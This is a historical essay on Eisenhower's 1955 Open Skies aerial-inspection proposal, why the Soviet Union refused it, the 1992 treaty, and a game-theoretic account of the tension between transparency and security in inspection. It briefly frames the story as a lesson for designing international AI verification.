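# Open Skies: from the rejected proposal of 1955 to the treaty of 1992, and what its long wait says about preparing AI verification

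## Surprise attack and the idea of inspection from the air

Open Skies is an arrangement in which states let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory, so that each can check whether the others are preparing for war. President Dwight D. Eisenhower proposed this to the Soviet Union, along with an exchange of military blueprints, at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The Soviet leaders rejected his Open Skies proposal. A much altered version became the Treaty on Open Skies, which members of NATO and the former Soviet bloc signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

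### The fear of surprise attack

The Soviet Union and the United States both suffered heavy losses from surprise attacks in 1941. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December. Both countries recovered and won their wars, but by the mid-1950s neither could count on recovering from a surprise nuclear attack.

Eisenhower had commanded the Normandy landings of 1944, so he knew surprise attack from the attacker's side. Haight (2009) recounts in *Ike and his Spies in the Sky* that as president Eisenhower worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor, and that in late 1954 he told the heads of the armed services that an enemy with the new weapons could knock out the United States within 30 days.

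*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history of its spy planes, describes how Soviet weapons repeatedly advanced faster than Americans expected. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, nearly three years before American experts had thought it could, and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. The same year, an American attaché spotted a new jet bomber at an airfield south of Moscow. NATO named it the Bison, and it looked like a match for the American B-52, which was just going into production. Also in 1953, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, pointed out that Soviet long-range bombers could hit American bombers at their home bases.

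The RAND point explains why a few hours of warning mattered so much. Bombers parked on a runway are easy targets, and an attacker who destroys enough of them may escape retaliation. If the defenders are warned in time to get their aircraft into the air, the attacker can no longer expect to escape retaliation and has much less reason to attack.

The CIA's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US Through Mid-1958* (1955) gave American intelligence agencies' estimate of how much warning the United States could expect. It was issued on 1 July, three weeks before the Geneva proposal. The analysts distinguished four grades of warning: that war was becoming likelier, that Soviet forces were becoming readier, that Moscow clearly intended to attack, and that it intended to attack at about a particular time. They doubted they would get the fourth, or perhaps even the third, without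 a spy high in the Soviet command or exceptional luck. The amount of warning also depended heavily on the size of the attack.

| Soviet air attack on the United States | Bombers | Warning the analysts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort, 1955 | about 950 | General warning 15 to 30 days ahead; specific warning 18 to 24 hours ahead |
| Surprise attack from forward bases, 1955 | about 450 | If detected, general warning of several days; specific warning 18 to 24 hours ahead |
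| Smaller attack under extraordinary secrecy, 1955 | about 250 | Little or no specific warning |
| Maximum effort, 1958 | about 1,100 | Specific warning 12 to 18 hours ahead, if analysts discovered the movement and read it correctly |

Most of the 950 bombers in the largest attack would have had to fly one-way missions, and preparing it would have taken at least several months. The smaller attack, with 250 bombers, was the greater worry because it could do enormous damage and might arrive without anyone in Washington noticing anything unusual beforehand. In an August 1955 draft of the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Annual Report to the National Security Council* (1955), the intelligence agencies said they were "even less optimistic" than the year before about their ability to warn of a surprise attack.

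The analysts thought Moscow was unlikely to start such a war deliberately before mid-1958. They judged that war, if it came, would most probably grow out of a local crisis that escalated further than either side had intended. Soviet leaders would then conclude that general war was unavoidable and that they had better strike first.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked how a small chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect. Suppose each side has some slight reason to fear the other. Each also knows that a frightened opponent may strike first to avoid being struck, which gives it more reason to fear. The opponent can work this out too, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players who fully understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. To the extent that fear does compound in this way, proof that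 one side's bombers are sitting idle has some value for that side as well as for its opponent.

### An open society and a closed one

The United States had very little proof of that kind. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that by 1949 the Soviet Union had concealed its bombers, missiles, submarines and nuclear plants. Border security kept agents out, and Soviet officials had made their telephone and telegraph links harder to tap. American intelligence officers resorted to questioning German prisoners of war and scientists returning from Soviet captivity. These returnees knew only fragments, and the supply of them was bound to run out.

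Photographs were scarcely better. In August 1953 Philip Strong of the CIA told a panel of Air Force advisers that the best intelligence available on the Soviet interior came from German air force photographs taken during the Second World War. These reached no farther than the Urals, and most covered only the land west of the Volga. American crews had tried to add to them by flying through gaps in Soviet radar cover, and one aircraft got 450 miles inland and photographed the Siberian town of Igarka. From 1950, however, Soviet fighters attacked aircraft that even approached the border. By 1955 the US Air Force was averaging more than a thousand reconnaissance flights a year around the edges of the communist bloc, according to the Intelligence Advisory Committee, but these flights mostly gathered information about the border areas.

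Eisenhower had asked a group of scientists, led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for help with the problem. By MIT's count, 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations before they delivered their report, *Meeting the Threat of a Surprise Attack*, on 14 February 1955. Extracts appear in the CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. The scientists wanted more "hard facts" behind the intelligence estimates, partly to provide warning and partly because ignorance could lead Washington to exaggerate the Soviet threat as easily as to miss it. They saw little hope of getting such facts from agents inside Russia, because of the security police and informers. Large surveillance satellites would have to wait for the rockets of the intercontinental missile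 programme and for solutions to several hard technical problems, so for the moment the United States could see the Soviet interior only by flying over it. The first satellite photographs arrived in August 1960.

Soviet intelligence officers had an easier job because Congress debated the American military budget in public, and newspapers and trade magazines wrote freely about new aircraft. In *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force*, Dunay treats this difference in transparency as the fundamental reason the two governments saw the same offer differently. A formally equal exchange of photographs would have taught the Americans a great deal they did not know. It would have taught the Soviet side less and deprived it of secrecy that it regarded as a military asset.

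### Inspection, verification and confidence

In 1952 the Beacon Hill Study Group, a team of experts working for the Air Force in Boston, considered how to photograph the Soviet Union without political trouble. It saw two options: pointing cameras across the border from friendly airspace, or entering Soviet airspace in aircraft that were much less likely to be detected or intercepted. Eisenhower's offer at Geneva added a third option, which was to fly over the country with Soviet permission. *Aerial inspection* is the observation of a state's territory from aircraft, with that state's consent and under agreed rules. An inspection aircraft may carry the same camera as a spy plane, but consent changes the legal status of the flight, and the rules determine matters such as where it may go.

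*On-site inspection* is a visit by foreign inspectors to a place on another state's territory. Inspectors can enter a building and see what is inside. An observation aircraft can cross hundreds of miles in an afternoon, but it can photograph buildings only from the outside. The two methods therefore work best together, because aerial photographs help show which places are worth visiting.

Either method can serve two different purposes. One is *verification*, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. If a treaty allows a state 1,000 tanks in a border region, for example, aircrews can photograph the depots and inspectors can visit some of them. Analysts then compare the count with the treaty limit, which they need in order to judge compliance. A count of 1,500 would point to a breach, but a count of 1,010 would call for judgement, since a few of the tanks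 might be wrecks or decoys, or someone might have counted them twice.

The other purpose is to reassure. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as announcing exercises or admitting observers, that reduces fear of attack without limiting weapons. In 1955, American analysts expected a surprise attack to start from forward airfields in the Kola peninsula, Chukotka and Kamchatka, but they admitted that they lacked the evidence to say firmly what each base could handle. No treaty limited the number of bombers there, so an American crew flying over with Soviet permission would have had no promise to verify. Yet if the crew had found short runways and no fuel tanks, the 250-bomber attack would have seemed much less likely. Finding long new runways full of aircraft would have alarmed the Americans, but it would not have shown that the Soviets had violated any agreement.

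Aerial inspection could offer only limited reassurance of this sort. In the July estimate, the CIA and its partner agencies considered what would happen if they missed the bombers' move to the forward bases and had to spot them after they arrived. Reconnaissance would have to be almost continuous, and even then delays in processing and interpreting the results might cut the warning to a few hours or nothing. Occasional flights were better suited to detecting slow preparations, such as the enlargement of a base, than those made the night before an attack.

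Eisenhower had both purposes in mind. In an earlier statement at the Geneva conference, which Dunay quotes, he asked for inspection to prevent frightful surprises, "whether by sudden attack or by secret violation of agreed restrictions". Guarding against sudden attack is confidence-building, and catching secret violations is verification. But in 1955 there were no agreed restrictions. Dunay points out that Eisenhower proposed inspections before governments had agreed on limits, the reverse of what later became the normal order in arms control.

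Disarmament talks had been running into the problem of inspection since 1946, when the United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its atomic bombs and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, told the other leaders that American experts still knew of no inspection method that could make certain nuclear weapons had been eliminated, and no accounting method that could establish what a government really spent on arms. Many past proposals, he said, were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection". He suggested starting with what inspectors could already do, testing it step by step, and cutting weapons only as far as the proven system would allow.

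Starting with surprise attack also required less of soldiers. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country can adopt schemes against surprise attack and still have a military policy. A general who would fight any cut in his bomber force might accept, or even want, an arrangement that made a sudden strike on it less likely. Schelling therefore thought that the armed services might eventually support such schemes.

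### From 1955 to 2021

The main dates are these:

- 1955: Eisenhower makes the Open Skies proposal on 21 July, and the Soviet Union rejects it.
- 1960: On 1 May Soviet forces shoot down a U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, and Eisenhower forbids further U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In August the United States recovers its first photographs from a satellite.
- 1986: In September the states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Soviet Union among them, accept aerial observation in the Stockholm Document, a politically binding set of confidence-building measures.
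- 1989: On 12 May President George H. W. Bush revives Eisenhower's idea and widens it to the allies on both sides, in NATO and in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.
- 1992: On 24 March governments sign the Treaty on Open Skies. The usual count is 27 signatories, though Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, give 26 initial ones.
- 2002: The treaty enters into force on 1 January, after late ratifications by Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.
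- 2020: The United States leaves the treaty in November.
- 2021: Russia leaves in December.

Thirty-four years passed between Eisenhower's speech and Bush's, and it is unclear whether that gap shows the value of early preparation. Eisenhower's proposal may have helped by giving negotiators an idea to use once the politics changed. But a proposal can wait for decades without anyone improving it, and the negotiators who finally need it may have to do most of the work again. Somebody in 1989 might also have thought of mutual overflights without Eisenhower's help. The question matters to people who work on AI verification, meaning methods by which one state could check whether another keeps an agreement about developing or using AI, because they are also designing inspections before governments have agreed on anything to inspect.

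## How the 1955 proposal was made

Nelson Rockefeller brought the Open Skies proposal to Eisenhower. He was a special assistant to the president who ran no department, and the Secretary of State did not welcome his advice. In June 1955, Rockefeller gathered experts at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, to work out what the United States might propose at the Geneva summit some weeks later.

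### The panel at Quantico

Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the group, known as the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel. Paul Linebarger, a professor who specialised in psychological warfare, contributed a paper on straining the alliance between Moscow and Beijing. The members collected tactical moves "for exacting from the enemy genuine concessions without sacrifice of deterrent strength", but did not claim to be writing a strategy for the summit.

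The Quantico panel made many proposals, which Taquey (1955) went through for a government colleague on 17 June in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*. The panel wanted an agreement to expand trade between East and West, freedom for people to travel anywhere for peaceful purposes, and a convention on open international communications once both sides had agreed to stop jamming. It also wanted Moscow to lift the tolls on the highway to Berlin before the conference began, and it outlined a gradual settlement for Germany. For arms control, it suggested inspection, aircraft overflights and a scientific conference on fallout.

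An editors' note to the State Department's published *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* traces Eisenhower's offer to two passages in the panel's report, one calling for "free overflights of aircraft" and another, in an appendix, for "a mutual inspection of military installations". Eisenhower kept the overflights, but in July he offered the Soviet leaders blueprints of American installations rather than visits to them.

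The panel argued for acting in 1955 because it expected the American position to weaken. Taquey wrote that most of the papers described an American military lead that had been shrinking since 1945 and would become a Soviet lead by 1960, especially in technology. The panel also assumed that the United States was still bargaining from strength. If both were true, concessions would be easier to get at Geneva than at any later summit. Taquey doubted that both were true. He thought a really strong government would look after its strength and lull its opponent, not search frantically for a "solution".

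Taquey's more basic complaint was that the panel had avoided any American concession and so had drawn up demands that Moscow had little reason to meet. He thought it beneath the dignity of the president's office "to make proposals which we know the enemy will reject", and he expected such proposals to divide the allies. He objected to overflights because he thought a "purely technical" disarmament plan of that kind would not capture anyone's imagination, but he did not single them out as a proposal that Moscow would reject.

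The next reviewer, Lieutenant Colonel Corso, found the panel too hopeful, whereas Taquey had found it too unyielding. His short memorandum, *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (Corso, 1955), has the same title as the document it criticises. In it he called the panel naive about communism and denied that Soviet leaders were acting from fear of American strength. The panel had treated trust as essential to arms control, and Corso answered that communists could not be trusted as long as they were communists. None of his ten objections concerned overflights, and neither he nor Taquey seems to have noticed that the list contained the proposal for which people would remember the summit.

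### Rockefeller and Dulles

John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, objected to the source of the advice at least as much as to its content. On 12 July Rockefeller left him a copy of "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", a booklet for the president. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, wrote that he had glanced through it and that many of its proposals were not in line with State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that the Secretary of State was supposed to be the president's principal adviser on foreign affairs. Some presidents had preferred private advisers, he said, but he was not inclined to be Secretary of State on those terms.

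Rockefeller replied that he had not thought of it that way. He said he did not know how to do his job any other way, and would be glad to give it up if there was no real role for him. He then asked whether he could attend a NATO meeting in Paris. Dulles said he had already had to cut the list of participants and doubted he could fit Rockefeller in.

In his note, Dulles was defending his department's place in making policy, and he did not mention overflights. He had a procedural argument, because the National Security Council, the president's senior forum on defence and foreign policy, had adopted its statement of policy for the summit on 7 July. Eisenhower approved it on 11 July, according to an editorial note in the State Department's *Development of the Final United States Position*. Rockefeller's booklet carried the same date.

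Dulles also saw the summit's purpose as modest. On 16 July in Geneva, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955), he advised Eisenhower to remind the British and French leaders that the conference would look for "approaches" to difficult problems and would not try to settle matters of substance. A concrete offer to start photographing each other's countries at once did not fit that purpose well.

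### From Paris to the president's villa

Rockefeller did get to Paris, where he found allies whom Dulles could not dismiss as easily: Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services); General Alfred Gruenther, who commanded NATO's forces and was an old friend of Eisenhower's; Robert Anderson, Deputy Secretary of Defense; and Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament. They discussed the Quantico ideas and recommended them to Eisenhower by telegram on Tuesday 19 July.

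The group then travelled to Geneva and met the president and Dulles at six the next evening. Livingston Merchant, the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs, arrived just as the meeting began. According to his account, reproduced in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, they discussed the proposal at length, and nobody argued against it or against announcing it the next day.

They argued about whether Eisenhower should speak only about the aerial proposal or include it in a general statement on disarmament. Merchant thought the whole world would expect the president to deal with the subject at some length. Eisenhower chose to open with a general statement, but Merchant believed that on the evening before the speech the president had still not decided whether to include the offer in it or raise it later in the session.

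Everyone present agreed to keep the plan from the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation. The secrecy preserved the surprise, but it also meant that very few people could find fault with the plan. Radford's support helped Rockefeller, since a chairman of the Joint Chiefs who disliked having Soviet aircraft over American bases could probably have stopped the plan. But the heads of the services, whose bases Soviet crews would photograph, were not at the meeting.

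### What Eisenhower offered

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the session on the afternoon of 21 July and opened the discussion of disarmament with his government's proposals of 10 May. These included ceilings on armed forces (1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China) and a phased ban on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower replied with a general statement on the need for inspection. Partway through, he said he had been searching for something that would convince everyone of American sincerity, and he turned to the Soviet delegates.

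Eisenhower proposed that the two countries "immediately" give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", covering the whole of each country, and "ample facilities for aerial reconnaissance". The visitors could take all the pictures they chose and carry them home to study. He placed no limit on cameras and named no closed areas.

Eisenhower called the arrangement "but a beginning" that would make a fuller system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. He also wanted the United Nations disarmament subcommittee, where the powers had been negotiating, to give priority to studying inspection. The Americans and Russians would start flying immediately, while diplomats worked more slowly on a system for everyone.

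The lights in the hall went out at 4:42 p.m., as Eisenhower finished speaking. "Well, I didn't know I would put out the lights with that," he said.

Anthony Eden and Edgar Faure, the British and French prime ministers, praised Eisenhower's speech and then put forward schemes of their own. Faure wanted governments to publish the size of their forces and their military budgets, with inspectors to check the figures. Eden proposed joint inspection of the forces facing each other in Europe, in an agreed zone on both sides of the dividing line. Eisenhower had not mentioned inspecting forces there.

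Eisenhower left out most of the operational details. He did not say what a blueprint should include, whose aircraft would make the flights, how many flights there would be, how much notice the host would get or who else would be on board. The "facilities" he offered could have meant an American airfield for a Soviet aircraft, or an American aircraft for a Soviet photographer. The exchange covered only what lay "within our countries", which included Soviet bombers based at home but excluded the growing network of American bases abroad.

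### From the speech to the outline plan

The detailed work began after the speech. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records a meeting in Washington on 28 July at which Eisenhower and his advisers reviewed the summit. Dulles suggested sending Moscow a note with further details of the plan. Stassen interrupted to say that his task force was already developing the plan and drafting a note. He wanted it made clear that the two countries would not exchange nuclear weapon designs, an exception Eisenhower had not mentioned when he offered a "complete" blueprint a week earlier. Eisenhower said that of course they would not.

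Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, called the plan a practical beginning of inspection and thought states would be less afraid if they knew where a potential enemy's forces were. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, objected. He imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment during their "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. That would answer this objection only if the two governments agreed on a limit, and Eisenhower had not proposed one on 21 July.

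On 30 August the United States gave the UN disarmament subcommittee in New York an outline plan for carrying out the Geneva proposal. The speech less than six weeks earlier had described the arrangement in only a few sentences, and American diplomats now had a written plan to negotiate over. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and on 19 September Bulganin set out objections in a letter to Eisenhower. In October the Americans extended the offer beyond the two countries and accepted inspectors on the ground.

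| Point | Eisenhower on 21 July | What American officials added later in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | "Complete", with no exceptions named | Nuclear weapon designs left out (28 July, in private) |
| Number of aircraft | Not stated | Dulles thought relatively few might do (28 July, in private) |
| Territory | The United States and the Soviet Union | Other countries too, and with them American bases overseas (7 October) |
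| Inspectors on the ground | None offered | The ground control teams that Moscow wanted, alongside the flights (11 October) |

### How well prepared was it?

Dunay and colleagues find the outlines of the proposal "fairly vague" and suggest that an apparent lack of advance work may be the reason. They offer two other explanations. Leaders often leave an initiative vague on purpose so that lower officials can work out the details, and there is little point in detailing an offer that the other side is unlikely to accept.

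In a later book about the episode, Rostow traced the proposal to the Quantico meeting. He had chaired that meeting, so he was not a neutral witness, but the State Department's editors found the same origin in the documents. The caption to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* instead credits Stassen as "largely responsible for drafting" the proposal. A photograph caption is weak evidence, but Stassen did raise similar ideas before the Quantico panel reported. On 26 May he gave Eisenhower his first full report on disarmament, which stressed the danger of surprise attack and the part that aircraft and photography should play in any inspection system.

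So aerial inspection was already under discussion inside the government when Rockefeller's experts met. They seem to have added the suggestion that Eisenhower could offer overflights at the summit, before any disarmament agreement. Rostow may well be right about where the offer came from, and this does not conflict with the vagueness Dunay and colleagues noticed in it. Officials had spent about two months on the idea but very little time on how it would work. If Bulganin had accepted on the spot, the Americans would have had no agreed position on whose aircraft would fly.

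The way Eisenhower's administration handled disarmament made careful preparation harder. State Department editors note that Stassen spent much of his time trying to settle differences between agencies. A proposal that had gone through all the agencies would have been more detailed by July, if it had survived. Rockefeller avoided that process by going through Paris, which is probably one reason the offer was both so bold and so sketchy.

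### Did the Americans mean it?

Historians have disagreed about whether Eisenhower wanted the Soviet leaders to accept. He may have been sincerely trying to reduce the danger of surprise attack, testing whether Moscow was serious about disarmament, or making an attractive offer that he expected them to reject.

One reason to think the offer was sincere is Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack, which lasted throughout his eight years in office, according to Hall (1992) in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*. His exchanges with Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, straight after the speech also fit a sincere offer. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev dismissed the offer as propaganda and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower replied that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets would take his. The next day Khrushchev remarked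 that some people made proposals knowing that others would turn them down. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." This is Eisenhower's own account, given to his advisers, but the reply would have been reckless if he was counting on a refusal.

Dulles told the same meeting that the offer was not "a mere propaganda move" and that nobody should follow it up as if it were a stunt. He wanted to wait at least a month before criticising Moscow for not accepting. People sometimes flatter a president's ideas when he is in the room, so Dulles's praise should not count for too much. His advice to wait deserves more weight, because a government seeking a quick propaganda victory would have criticised the Russians at once.

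Still, Washington cared about the propaganda. Rockefeller had put "psychological strategy" in the title of his booklet. Dulles was pleased that Geneva had put the Soviet Union on the defensive, and Eisenhower said the meeting had been meant to correct a false picture of the United States. In a broadcast after the summit, quoted by Dunay and colleagues, Eisenhower said the principal purpose of the aerial proposal was "to convince every one of Western sincerity in seeking peace", and named disarmament as "another idea". In *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a critic complained that hardly any idea had ever received such worldwide publicity, and that the American commitment to it later became a handicap in negotiations.

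The historian John Lewis Gaddis, as Dunay and colleagues summarise him, holds that Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack was genuine but that the proposal was also part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace overtures. The two motives were compatible. Eisenhower could hope that Moscow would accept, which would give the United States its photographs, and still be content with a refusal, which would make the Soviet leaders look as though they had something to hide.

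Dunay and colleagues also quote a darker interpretation, that in 1955 the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but did not know accurately where all the targets were. On this view, aerial photographs would have filled the gap, making Open Skies a military intelligence measure "of the highest importance". Dunay and colleagues doubt that any American politician was planning such an attack. The targeting argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Washington expected the proposal to fail, because a Soviet refusal would have left the American target lists as incomplete as before. In any case, Eisenhower had already approved the U-2, which could look for targets without Soviet consent.

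The uneven terms are a stronger reason for doubt. In *Appendix Seven (Chapter Nine, Note 122)*, an online supplement to his work on the Cold War, Marc Trachtenberg calls the proposal "admittedly very one-sided". He argues that the administration knew the Soviet Union would insist on parity, and so had little interest in suggesting arrangements that Moscow might accept. He has a point about the terms of 21 July. American officials who badly wanted Soviet agreement would have considered what Moscow stood to gain, and would probably have noticed that the offer left out American bases overseas.

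The October changes are partly evidence against Trachtenberg's view. The Soviet Union had already refused by then, and the administration could have stopped there if that was all it wanted. Instead it offered to open its overseas bases to inspection and to accept the Soviet ground teams. These concessions may have been easier to make because Moscow already looked unlikely to accept, and they also kept the Soviet Union under public pressure. But they addressed real defects in the July offer. The most likely reading is that Eisenhower would have welcomed Soviet acceptance, that most of the people around him did not expect it, and that nobody had worked very hard before 21 July to make it possible.

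## Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet refusal took several months to become firm. On 21 July Bulganin seemed impressed by Eisenhower's sincerity, and he said nothing in public about the idea for two weeks. But as the session broke up, Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev saw the plan as a way to spy on the Soviet Union. Eisenhower concluded that Khrushchev was in charge of the delegation.

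Bulganin answered publicly on 4 August, in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. He was polite about the president's intentions but argued that photography would achieve little, because both countries were so large that a government could hide whatever it liked. He also objected that the plan covered only American and Soviet territory and left out forces that either country kept elsewhere.

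On 19 September Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower, again raising the foreign bases and asking how an exchange of photographs would lead to any reduction in arms. Eisenhower replied on 11 October that he was encouraged by Bulganin's full consideration of the proposal (*Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, 1955). He was recovering from a heart attack and said he could not answer the questions until his doctors let him do more.

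By then the Soviet tone was changing, as William Frye, who covered the United Nations for the *Christian Science Monitor*, described in a 1956 article for *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. Soviet officials had called the flights ineffective in August, and by winter they were calling them a menace. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said his government would look favourably on aerial photography in the "final stage" of reducing arms and banning atomic weapons. Frye took this as a refusal, because both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, so the final stage would never arrive. In February 1956 Bulganin dropped the word "final", and in March Soviet negotiators offered to consider photography at a "specified stage" but did not say which. That summer Andrei Gromyko, Molotov's former deputy, called the flights "notorious" and said they had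 nothing to do with disarmament.

### Espionage and the target lists

Soviet officials were right that the flights, even if legal, would collect military intelligence. The harm the photographs could do to the Soviet Union mattered more than the flights' legality, and by the winter of 1955 Soviet officials expected the US Air Force to use them to identify targets.

Dunay and colleagues quote Allan Krass, a physicist who wrote about verification. Krass later argued that Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out an attack, was short of data on a rapidly growing list of targets.

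Secrecy gave the Soviet Union some of the protection that it would otherwise have had to get by building more bombers. An attacker can find cities on any map, but to prevent retaliation it must know where nearly all of the enemy's bombers are. As long as American planners could not locate many Soviet bases, they could not count on destroying enough of the bombers in a first strike.

The argument holds even if no American politician was planning an attack. A Soviet general had to consider what a later president might do with the photographs, which the Soviet Union could not take back. American officials came to believe that the worry was real. A secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 concluded that the main Soviet concern about inspection was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets.

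Soviet crews would have photographed American bases in return, but they had much less to learn. Nobody could have hired an aircraft to photograph the Urals, whereas Frye reckoned that anyone could photograph 99 per cent of American territory that way, and he was sure the Russians had done so. *Soviet-Bloc Intelligence Activities*, an American counter-intelligence report, describes one attempt, in which a Soviet diplomat named Piunev offered a photographer $700 to rent an aeroplane and photograph New York at a height and scale that he specified. The United States expelled him in 1954. Soviet officials went on collecting aerial photographs of American cities, and in January 1955 the State Department restricted what kinds of data Soviet citizens could acquire.

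Frye suspected that Moscow also had a political reason to refuse, which was to keep its forced-labour camps secret. Aerial photographs would have shown the camps in detail, and the United States could have published the images. This was a guess, and he admitted that Americans had no way of knowing what Soviet leaders were thinking.

### Hiding things in a large country

Frye thought Bulganin's point about size was wrong, provided the Americans hired enough people to study the negatives. He was probably right about the weapons that mattered most in 1955. A heavy bomber needs a long runway, which is hard to hide and takes a long time to build. The objection was stronger for missiles. In the summer of 1956 the French delegate, Jules Moch, told the UN Disarmament Commission that aircraft would not find properly camouflaged rocket-launching platforms. Frye wanted radar and ground observers alongside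 the aircraft.

A Soviet official could reasonably have believed both Bulganin's claim and the charge of espionage, although they seem to contradict each other. If the Soviet Union could hide everything, American crews would have nothing to steal. But the flights could have found targets and still missed violations. One photograph is enough to put an airfield on a target list, because the airfield stays where it is, while a bomb in a warehouse does not show up in photographs. On that view, the Soviet Union would have borne most of the harm from inspection, and neither government would have got much assurance from it.

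### Foreign bases and the order of disarmament

Bulganin's objection about foreign bases was sound against the terms of 21 July, which left those bases out, but it was probably not the deciding reason for the refusal. American bombers in Europe and North Africa were much closer to Soviet targets than those in Nebraska. Yet Moscow did not soften its refusal when the Americans added the overseas bases in October. Dunay and colleagues point out that a worldwide scheme would have been even less practical and still of little net benefit to Moscow. Soviet crews would have photographed some bases in Britain or Turkey, but the Soviet interior would have been just as exposed as under the July terms.

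Soviet diplomats did more damage by complaining that Washington wanted "control without disarmament". The Soviet Union had itself proposed some inspection. Its plan of 10 May 1955 would have put foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for armies gathering. The plan's weakness, as Frye noted, was that an attacker could send bombers first and mobilise his army afterwards. Fixed observers suited a secretive government better than overflights did, because the host would know where they were and what they could see.

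The Americans called aerial inspection the "gateway to disarmament". When Soviet negotiators asked to see in writing what disarmament would follow, the Americans could not tell them, because the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office disagreed about it. According to Frye, the United States had itself proposed the troop ceilings in the Soviet plan in 1952, when it expected Moscow to refuse. Once Moscow accepted them, American officials worked out that meeting the ceilings would require them to abandon or strip their overseas bases, and they "placed a reservation" on everything they had previously proposed.

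Britain and France were embarrassed too. Their diplomats had spent years narrowing the gap between the two sides on troop cuts, and disarmament was popular with their voters. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to Eisenhower's and Bulganin's inspection plans and to any disarmament that was already feasible with safeguards. Most governments evidently approved of the flights but wanted some disarmament as well. In the spring of 1956 the United States offered to reduce its forces by about 14 per cent, to 2.5 million, but Moscow still wanted 1.5 million.

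### What inspection reveals besides cheating

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a general explanation for refusals of this kind. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to limit them. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they so seldom agree, because a government that means to comply could let inspectors in. But inspectors would also see other things, so even a government that means to comply may refuse them.

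Their model has two states, which can be called the host and the observer. In each round the observer either acts against the host, by going to war or building up its own forces, or offers a settlement of their disputes. If the host accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. The attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the observer detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the host admits inspectors. The number *δ*, which is below 1, discounts the future. The host will not cheat secretly if

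δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the observer can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the host would be with its new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, either because the new weapons appear or because the observer catches the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. Better inspection raises *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. The lowest *τ* that deters the host is the *transparency requirement*.

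But the same inspectors may learn where the host's forces are weak, which would help the observer in a war. If they learn enough, the observer gains more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit those weaknesses, than by keeping the agreement. The *security requirement* is therefore an upper limit on *τ*. An agreement with inspection is possible only if some level of inspection is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the host. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn nothing except whether the host was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

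The two requirements conflict more in some countries than in others. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites to be inspected, with one where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the open state learn little beyond what they could already have read. The United States and the Soviet Union differed in roughly this way in 1955.

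An example with invented numbers shows how identical flights could have unequal results. Suppose each country has 100 military sites, and Soviet planners already know where 90 of the American sites are, while American planners know only 40 of the Soviet ones. Both sides then make the same flights and find 70 per cent of the sites they did not know. The Soviet side discovers 7 of the 10 remaining American sites, while the Americans discover 42 of the 60 hidden Soviet sites, leaving 18 hidden.

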